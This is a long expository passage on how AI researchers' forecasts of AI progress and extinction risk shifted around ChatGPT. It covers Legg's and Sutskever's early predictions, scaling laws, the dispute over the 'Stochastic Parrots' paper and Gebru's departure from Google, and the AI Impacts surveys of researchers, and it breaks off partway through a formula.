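In the published interviews, none of these researchers describes coming to fear human extinction because of GPT-3 or ChatGPT, so there is little basis for grouping them with Hinton and Bengio. Quanta was asking about their field, though, so their not mentioning extinction is only weak evidence that they didn't fear it. When Callison-Burch used the word "existential", he was talking about his career. Someone who abandons a dissertation on sentiment classification has changed her mind about what models can do and what to research, but her timeline and her view of the risk may be the same as before. Michael's move into alignment may or may not reflect a fear of extinction, since he told Quanta that NLP would become irrelevant if it did not adapt, which is reason enough to change fields.

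The 2022 survey supports treating the two views separately. Only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement about scaling, while 36% thought catastrophe plausible. Even if everyone in the first group was also in the second, more than half of the people who took catastrophe seriously must have doubted that existing techniques would be enough for NLP.

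## AI lab staff and others who expected rapid progress before ChatGPT

Some people did not change their minds in 2023 because they had already expected rapid progress. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had believed since about 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s. By 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was writing that nearly all progress came from bigger experiments. In January 2020 an OpenAI team that included Dario Amodei published a formula for how much a language model improves with more computing power. Documents from the time record all three men's views. They are better evidence than interviews because people who turn out to be right tend to remember being surer than they were.

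### Legg's forecast of 2028

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, an annual review of predictions on his blog, wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His new probability distribution still peaked at 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 2050 date is much later than the 2009 range allows, so he was probably less sure of the upper end than he had made it sound. That year he also considered AI the greatest risk of the century, 12 years before he signed the Statement on AI Risk.

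He reasoned from trends in computing power, not from language models. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and extended the line to predict 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020, which was about two years too early. He concluded that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

Legg looked to neuroscience. Brains appeared to learn from rewards through temporal difference learning, a method computer scientists already used, in which the learner corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. Legg took this as a hint that a working design could include known methods. Nobody understood the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but he guessed that neural networks would be powerful enough to do its job within ten years. That was a good guess, given what transformers could do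 by 2019, but it doesn't imply any particular year for human-level AI.

In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident when equally clever and knowledgeable people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both fields had similar estimates, though he conceded there was "quite likely a selection bias here". When Shulman named an expert in both fields who strongly disagreed, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right."

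A survey described by h+ Magazine (2010) has the same weakness. Its respondents had attended a 2009 conference on AGI, and people who think human-level AI is centuries away seldom go to such conferences. Most respondents were optimistic that AGI would come fairly quickly, and even the most pessimistic gave some milestones at least a 10% chance within a few decades.

Legg has kept his forecast date of 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now applies it to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and expects AGI that covers the whole range of human thought three to six years later. In 2009 he described the target only as "roughly human level", so it is hard to say whether he has made it easier. He also predicted then that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it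 did, and the target is loose enough that they might have a point.

### What Sutskever wrote to Musk

As Fortune (2025) recounts, Sutskever and Hinton were two of the three people behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Some of Sutskever's emails from OpenAI's early years are public because Elon Musk, another co-founder, later sued the company. OpenAI (2024) published a selection to support its side of the dispute and embarrass Musk, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, on LessWrong, combines these with emails released in court. OpenAI had no obvious reason to choose emails that made Sutskever's forecasts look good, and several of the emails it chose don't make them look good.

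In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He wrote that talented people produced such ideas and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he was writing that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly".

In between, OpenAI had found that a program it was training to play the video game Dota 2 improved as more computers worked on a single experiment. Engineers had also learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips. Before that, a large cluster had mostly let a company run many small experiments at once, so a university could keep up. Sutskever had therefore changed his mind too, more than five years before Hinton, and he could name the observations that had changed it.

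Sutskever still thought ideas were missing, and in July 2017 he listed several open problems, such as how a system could use what it knew about one thing to learn another, or adapt to unfamiliar situations. Bengio would have agreed with much of that list as late as 2022. But Sutskever expected the speed of progress on these problems to depend mainly on hardware. He compared computers to particle accelerators, because a physicist can't make up for a machine that is too small by being clever. He thought researchers would find the right algorithms if they had fast enough computers.

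These emails also contain forecasts specific enough to check.

| Sutskever's forecast, June or July 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's program masters one-on-one Dota 2 within a month | It beat the world's best players in August, about a month late |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) by the end of August | Nobody has yet |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, or does a similar trick, within six months | OpenAI's robot hand solved a cube in 2019 |
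| Robotics is "completely solved" within three years | It was not |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions within three years | GPT-4 still ranked below the 5th percentile on one competition site in 2023 |
| Convincing chatbots exist within three years, but none passes the Turing test | Roughly right |

AI systems have since become very good at programming competitions, so that forecast was too early but not absurd. He made a bigger mistake about method. He thought researchers might have enough computing power for AGI in as little as four years, and would then find the algorithm in two to four more by having agents compete in simulated worlds. He mentioned chatbots as something AI would produce, but he didn't mention predicting text as a way to reach general intelligence. He also thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, and AI companies have since spent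 many times that.

The July email was partly a request for money. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and Musk could pay for them, which gave Sutskever a reason to call computers the bottleneck and to promise quick results. Musk soon lost confidence. By OpenAI's account, he said in January 2018 that the company was on a path to certain failure unless it merged with his carmaker, Tesla, and he resigned as co-chair the next month.

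### A formula for prediction error

Neither Legg nor Sutskever could say how much improvement a given amount of computing power would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked this out for language models. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they gave each model enough data and chose its size well for the available computing power, the error followed a simple curve:

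*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α

*L* is the loss, the average penalty per token for poor predictions. *C* is the amount of computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second. *C*₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, and α, about 0.050, determines how quickly the loss falls as *C* increases.

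The formula gives a loss of about 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day of computation and 2.37 for ten. Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. In this example, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 7% to 9%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times (2²⁰) as much computation.

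These gains were small and expensive, but remarkably regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the design of the network hardly mattered. Its ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. If the curve continued, a company could get better predictions by spending more money, without a new idea. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". OpenAI described GPT-3 four months later.

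Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size and data held up less well than the curve. They recommended using most of any extra computing power to make models larger, so a tenfold increase would go toward a model about five times larger and only twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* says this advice led to models as large as GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, and its Chinchilla model outperformed a model four times larger that was trained with the same computing power. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because models trained according to their advice would by then have too little data. Developers have gone far beyond that point and models have kept improving, partly because they were trained on much more text.

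Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project", according to the paper, and he, Kaplan and McCandlish later helped found Anthropic. The paper is good evidence that he took scaling seriously in January 2020. He has since said that he believed in it years earlier, but that is a recollection. The paper gives no date for human-level AI and does not discuss its dangers, so it is evidence only of what he believed about capabilities. Kaplan and colleagues also cautioned that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They suspected that smooth improvement in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

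### Bowman and the leaderboard

The scaling paper was public, and an academic could have reached a similar conclusion without it. Sam Bowman was an associate professor at New York University when researchers were competing to beat BERT on language benchmarks. He told Quanta Magazine that when a team wanted to appear on the leaderboard, he often checked that its result made sense. He noticed that more and more entries were "old or simple ideas scaled up".

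Bowman says most of his colleagues assumed that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. He came to think that scale would largely determine how much they improved, and he expected powerful general systems and higher stakes if the trend continued for a few years. He also recalls that the people scaling up models in industry had little contact with academic NLP, where many saw them as outsiders.

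Bowman said this in 2025, after he had joined Anthropic, so hindsight may have made his account neater. But he did oversee the leaderboards, and he helped run the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, few of whom thought scaling would be enough. The winning entries were public, though few people had to examine every one as he did. His case suggests that seeing many results mattered more than working for a company.

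### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI used the same approach to forecast GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a slightly different formula,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

in which *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing power grows. The constant *c* is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

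OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs, an ability that people care about. Before training finished, it registered forecasts for a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest and dividing the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for one group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used for training.

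Other abilities did not follow a curve. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise when the outcome is misleading, such as when somebody takes terrible odds and wins. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the bet by its result, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that Bengio and Hu cited that same month as a reason to doubt that further scaling would make models reliable.

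Exam results were just as uneven. OpenAI estimated that GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the 90th. On the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, both scored 4 out of 6.

A smooth improvement can produce a jump like the one on the bar exam. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to solve a problem. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. To predict the jump, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the problem takes and how reliable the model will be at each, which can't be worked out from the average loss over all kinds of text. More than a year after GPT-4, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still treated such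 forecasts as an open problem and called for designing tests with predictable scores.

### The surprise at ChatGPT's reception

The formulas also did not predict how people would react. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a demonstration, and some of its staff have since said they did not expect it to become so popular. According to Fortune, the launch "accidentally derailed" Sutskever's plans.

OpenAI's staff were understandably surprised by how much ChatGPT mattered, because they already knew InstructGPT. GPT-4's exam results also suggest that tuning with human feedback can add little to what a model knows. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned version did no better on average than the model before tuning. Researchers who judged models by their loss and benchmark scores had little reason to expect a chat interface to make such a difference.

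Insiders therefore learned more from ChatGPT about the public than about AI. Hinton, who had access to Google's PaLM, was in much the same position.

### Better evidence, or selection and money?

Insiders had some advantages. They could use the largest models first and pay for experiments that tested their own predictions. Sutskever had watched a game-playing program improve as he added computers. An OpenAI employee who had seen the forecast of GPT-4's loss come true had better reason to trust the next forecast than someone who had only read the 2020 paper.

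Privileged access does not fully explain why some people expected rapid progress. Legg based his forecast on published research and made it before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Bowman worked at a university. LeCun and Bengio could also read the scaling paper from January 2020. They did not have to change their minds to accept it, because they could agree that larger models would predict text better and still deny that better prediction would produce reasoning.

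Selection probably explains much of the agreement inside the companies. In December 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought OpenAI's recruits were "all motivated by the mission", which was to build advanced AI for everybody's benefit. People who thought this impossible had little reason to apply. Employees' forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are therefore not independent of one another, and outside forecasters are a better check on their dates. The employees could still be right. Hindsight adds a second selection effect, because few people now look up researchers who were equally confident in 2009 about approaches that failed.

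Money is a weaker explanation for these beliefs. In *OpenAI Email Archives*, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, lists rivals' offers from February 2016. One researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI's founding team earned $275,000 plus some stock. Notes from August 2017 record Brockman's view that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up higher pay at Google. Both men could have earned more elsewhere without believing that AGI was near.

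That changed as the company's prospects improved. In a September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" influence their decisions. They were discussing who would control the company, not forecasting AI progress. In the same email they criticised AI experts who dismissed safety because those experts did not really believe they would build AGI. By 2023, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could become very rich if larger models kept improving, which gave them a financial reason to keep expecting rapid progress.

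Amodei's later forecasts deserve the same caution, since he now runs a company that sells AI for programming. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* calls this "dead wrong", and the prediction had not come true across the software industry by the deadline. But AI's share of new code kept rising afterwards, so his mistake, like several of Sutskever's in 2017, was mainly about speed.

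## AI ethics researchers' criticism of the late warnings

Some researchers had warned publicly about large language models before ChatGPT, though they did not expect the models to become intelligent. Their best-known warning is a paper from March 2021. Two of its four named authors had lost their jobs at Google in the months before it appeared. When Hinton and Bengio gave their own warnings in 2023, AI ethics researchers objected to both the content and the lateness of those warnings.

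### What the 2021 paper argued

The paper began with a private message on Twitter. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, asked Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus thought experiment, whether anyone had written about the drawbacks of ever larger language models. Bender told Quanta Magazine that people around Gebru kept pushing for a bigger model because OpenAI had one.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) begin with the environmental harm from large language models. They cite an estimate that training one translation model released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times what an average person causes in a year. That training included an automated search through many network designs, so the figure does not represent an ordinary training run. They also ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under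 water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of English models when nobody builds similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

They also objected to the training data, because a huge collection of text can still represent a narrow group of people. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered the web for pages resembling the ones used for GPT-2. Google cleaned another large dataset by discarding every page with any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

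They also thought the models were leading research astray. In their view, a program that did well on a test of understanding had found a way to pass without understanding anything, so researchers were pursuing high scores and learning little about language from them. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together bits of text it has seen, based on how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning.

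The last objection is that readers automatically imagine a person with intentions behind any fluent text, and may therefore trust a statement for which nobody is accountable. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". The paper also warns that extremists could fill recruitment forums with generated posts. It mentions services that write students' term papers, nearly two years before ChatGPT made that a common complaint. It does not discuss extinction or machines taking control.

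### Two departures from Google

Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020, and Google says she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains an email from each side. Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. By her account, after two months her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had made them.

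Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it had gone to the conference before they responded. He said they then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The published version does cite research on smaller and more efficient models, though the draft may have differed. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone he had consulted, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. She told Fortune (2020) that her managers ended her employment immediately because of the message to the mailing list. If both accounts are accurate, she made a conditional offer to leave later and Google removed her at once, which is closer to a dismissal than a resignation. She described her time at the company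 to MIT Technology Review (2020) as "constant fighting".

Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, on 19 February 2021. The paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and its acknowledgements mention other authors whose employer had made them remove their names. According to Fortune (2021), Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), and the two statements may both be true. Alex Hanna, a Google employee who worked closely with both women, accused the company of a "smear campaign" against them, according to NDTV. Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure on the day it fired Mitchell but did not release the findings, so outsiders cannot check its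 account of that departure.

### The charge of late conversion

Hinton worked at Google throughout this dispute. In a Fast Company interview in May 2023, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, called Hinton's media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks much earlier in their careers. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

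In a CNN interview on 2 May, Hinton told Jake Tapper that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on AI, Korn reported. When Tapper raised Gebru's case, Hinton answered that her concerns were different from his and less existentially serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He added that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

This reply compares the size of two harms and leaves out how likely they are. Even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by eight billion people, gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than almost any present harm from AI. Critics who regard the danger as imaginary would not accept the 1% estimate. Hinton's reply also does not answer Whittaker's point, because he could have defended a colleague's right to publish without sharing her concerns. His remark about leaving first even supports Whittaker's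 case. He resigned partly because he thought employees censor themselves, and Gebru's departure had given Google's employees a good reason to do so. In his defence, he did not yet believe in 2020 that AI was close to being dangerous, so he was not hiding the warning he gave later.

Others complained about whose warnings got attention. The Daily Dot wrote that Hinton was far from the first to warn about AI and faced far fewer consequences than his predecessors. In 2023, Rolling Stone India contrasted Gebru, whom Google had pushed out over her paper, with the men who "cried crisis" once language models were widespread. It noted that Hinton made the front page of The New York Times.

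The difference in treatment is real, but sex is only one possible explanation. Hinton had a Turing Award and spoke five months after ChatGPT's release, when newspapers wanted stories about AI. Shane Legg's 2011 statement that AI was the century's greatest risk did not make him famous. Journalists also sought out the ethics researchers once the subject was popular. Bender told Quanta that she counted only five workdays without media contact between January and June 2023. These cases don't provide a fair test, which would compare men and women of similar standing who gave the same warning at the same time.

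### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" among its sources, and the paper's four named authors rejected the letter within days. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, published their statement on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter ignored three harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

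The statement is a little unfair to the letter, since the watermarks the letter recommends are a response to synthetic media. The statement also attributes concern about powerful future machines to longtermism, which it calls a dangerous ideology. That may be true of some people at the Future of Life Institute, but Bengio, whom the statement names as a signatory, distanced himself from longtermism when he explained why he had signed.

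In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". That June, the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, responds to the editorial and quotes its call for serious discussion of "actual risks". The word "actual" implies that extinction is not a real risk, which is the question in dispute.

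In the preamble to his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio answered that he had already worked on discrimination and on the concentration of power, through the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI and a project with the United Nations. He also proposed a single regulatory framework for all of AI's harms, centred on human rights. He had told the Associated Press in May that the short-term and long-term dangers were both "very serious", in remarks that Fortune (2023) carried.

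Bengio's proposals overlap a good deal with those in the DAIR statement. He wanted audits and reporting requirements, and the statement called for companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. Both called for people outside the companies to have a say. They differ more in what they count as danger. In the same FAQ, Bengio describes existing special-purpose systems as "already safe (but not always fair and accurate)", although police had arrested a man because such software mistranslated a greeting.

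The DAIR statement also objects that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the products can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. Later that year, Bender and Hanna argued in Scientific American that such talk suits technology companies. Warning that a product is dangerous can make it sound valuable, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk. But the pause letter asked those companies to stop training their best models, which would have hurt their business. Commercial interest is also a poor guide to who is right, because people on both sides worked for AI companies. Meta employed LeCun while he was telling the public that the danger was nonsense.

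### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, on one topic: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

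Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted *P* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

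| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

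Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts, though only one of them is clearly more than chance. The seventh, the impact rating in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It did not fall again in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published figures for the third experiment imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely. As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

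The experiments have two weaknesses as a test of what happened in 2023. They measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, which is much less exposure than months of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through that coverage, so if it had already distracted people, five more headlines might have made little difference.

The results also cannot show what happened to funding or legislation. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both extinction research and discrimination. Parliamentary time and front-page space are also limited. Whether the ethics researchers lost money would depend on what the donors would otherwise have funded. A donor who moves money from pandemic research to AI extinction takes nothing from them, but a government with a fixed AI budget might. To find out, researchers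 would have to compare grants and bills before and after 2023. Hoes qualified her claim in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give people who fear extinction a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they argue that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public action. If talk of extinction moves the public so little, it probably doesn't distract them much from nearer harms either. But the harms in these messages differ somewhat from those in "Stochastic Parrots", so a campaign could follow this advice without mentioning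 biased data or exploited workers.

### What the criticisms imply about the danger

Most of these criticisms could be correct without Hinton or Bengio being wrong about AI. Hinton may have failed Gebru in 2020, but that does not affect whether his argument about digital copies sharing what they learn is sound. If newspapers ignored women and listened to men, the newspapers were at fault. If the warnings diverted money from urgent work, they did harm, but they could still be true.

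Hinton's conduct matters a little more when he asks readers to trust him, as with his estimate of 5 to 20 years. They can't check it by following a calculation, so they have to rely partly on his judgement and sincerity. Someone who agrees with Whittaker that he was seeking redemption might give the estimate less weight. On the other hand, he could have retired quietly with his reputation intact.

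The claim that language models only imitate understanding is different, because it contradicts what the two men came to believe about the models. If GPT-4 merely recombined text it had seen, Bengio's main reason for shortening his timeline was wrong. The evidence is mostly against the critics on this point, since PaLM could explain a new joke and later models passed many of the tests that earlier models had failed.

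A language model can be dangerous even if it doesn't understand what it writes. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes how extremists could use one to produce convincing posts, and Bengio's fear that someone will turn a capable model to malicious ends doesn't depend on the model's understanding either. He also fears a machine that pursues goals of its own. Such a machine would have to plan well, and he and the critics disagree most on that point.

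Bender, at least, had not softened her criticism by 2025. That spring she and Hanna published *The AI Con*, which treats predictions of doom and of utopia as two versions of the same hype. They recommend ridicule as one way for the public to resist.

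## What surveys and forecasts show about the wider field

Reporters sought out Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter because they were famous and had changed their minds, and seldom covered little-known researchers who saw no reason to revise their views after ChatGPT. The best available check on whether the famous cases were typical is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group has asked large numbers of AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, including a few months before ChatGPT's release and about a year after it.

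### One survey, repeated

The surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents judge feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the last survey before ChatGPT, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next one. AI Impacts ran another in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gave its main results in the Hungarian press.

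| | June–August 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | Recent authors at two conferences | Recent authors at six conferences and journals | Recent authors at the same six |
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do all occupations | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
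| Chance of extinction or similar, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, average | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059 and later corrected it by a year. The 2016 forecast was 2061, so the date hardly changed over the six years in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months.

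Researchers in general moved in the same direction as Bengio at about the same time, but much less. His 90% range for human-level AI ended in 2043, four years before the date by which the surveyed researchers gave it an even chance. Bengio was one of the respondents; Grace and colleagues thank him by name among the participants.

The survey's respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, in both 2022 and 2023. On average these came forward by only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most were already less than ten years away, so they could not have come 13 years closer as HLMI did, but their shift was also smaller in proportion. HLMI had been 37 years away and came about a third closer, whereas a milestone eight years away that moves by one year comes only an eighth closer. Researchers seem to have changed their minds less about particular tasks than about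 where the whole field was heading. Either GPT-4 or the growing investment in AI might have prompted this, and the survey did not ask which.

### The risk estimates stayed put

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk barely changed between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that shorter timelines did not frighten them as they frightened Bengio. The median stayed at 5% on the broadest question, about AI causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and at 10% on a question specifying that people had failed to control the AI. On a separate question about how good or bad HLMI would be in the long run, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

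Only 149 people answered the broadest question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a real change of three or four percentage points, though not a large rise. Answers may have stayed stable partly because the question has no deadline. A researcher can expect HLMI sooner without changing her answer, unless she thinks people will now have too little time to make AI safe. Bengio came to that conclusion, but most of his colleagues apparently did not.

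The median then doubled to 10% by December 2024, while the average rose by about two points. A small shift in opinion can double the median because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave an answer of at least 10%. When that share passes one half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%.

The median respondent in 2024 put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which is very high for a typical view in any profession. Hinton's "50 per cent" was much less typical, since only 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10%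 or more and called that absurdly high.

Researchers' support for safety work had also grown before ChatGPT. The share who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and has since risen to 72%. In mid-2022, 36% of NLP researchers already thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Support for slower progress hardly changed after ChatGPT, at about 35% of respondents in 2023 and 34% in 2024, though the share who wanted "much slower" progress grew from 5% to 9%.

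Most researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% of the 2024 respondents thought AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also cited by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. The studies do not contradict each other, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still spend most days worrying about something else. By comparison, Hinton and Bengio look unusual for having reorganised their working lives around the danger.

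### Decades that depend on the wording

The dates in the table deserve less trust than their precision suggests. A machine that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, but respondents in 2023 expected the ability to do every job to come 69 years later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 survey "a very large survey full of contradictions".

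Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before considering all occupations, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made them more cautious. Some may also have assumed that jobs, unlike tasks, involve physical work, or may have estimated when employers would actually replace people.

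Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a set of dates and asked how likely HLMI was by each. It gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the dates. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Even 34 years is less than the 37 that AI Impacts got in 2022 by combining both versions, which is good evidence that the shift was real.

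The published year also hides a calculation. Each person gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) through them, giving that person's probability of HLMI within *t* years, and averaged the curves of all *N* people:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

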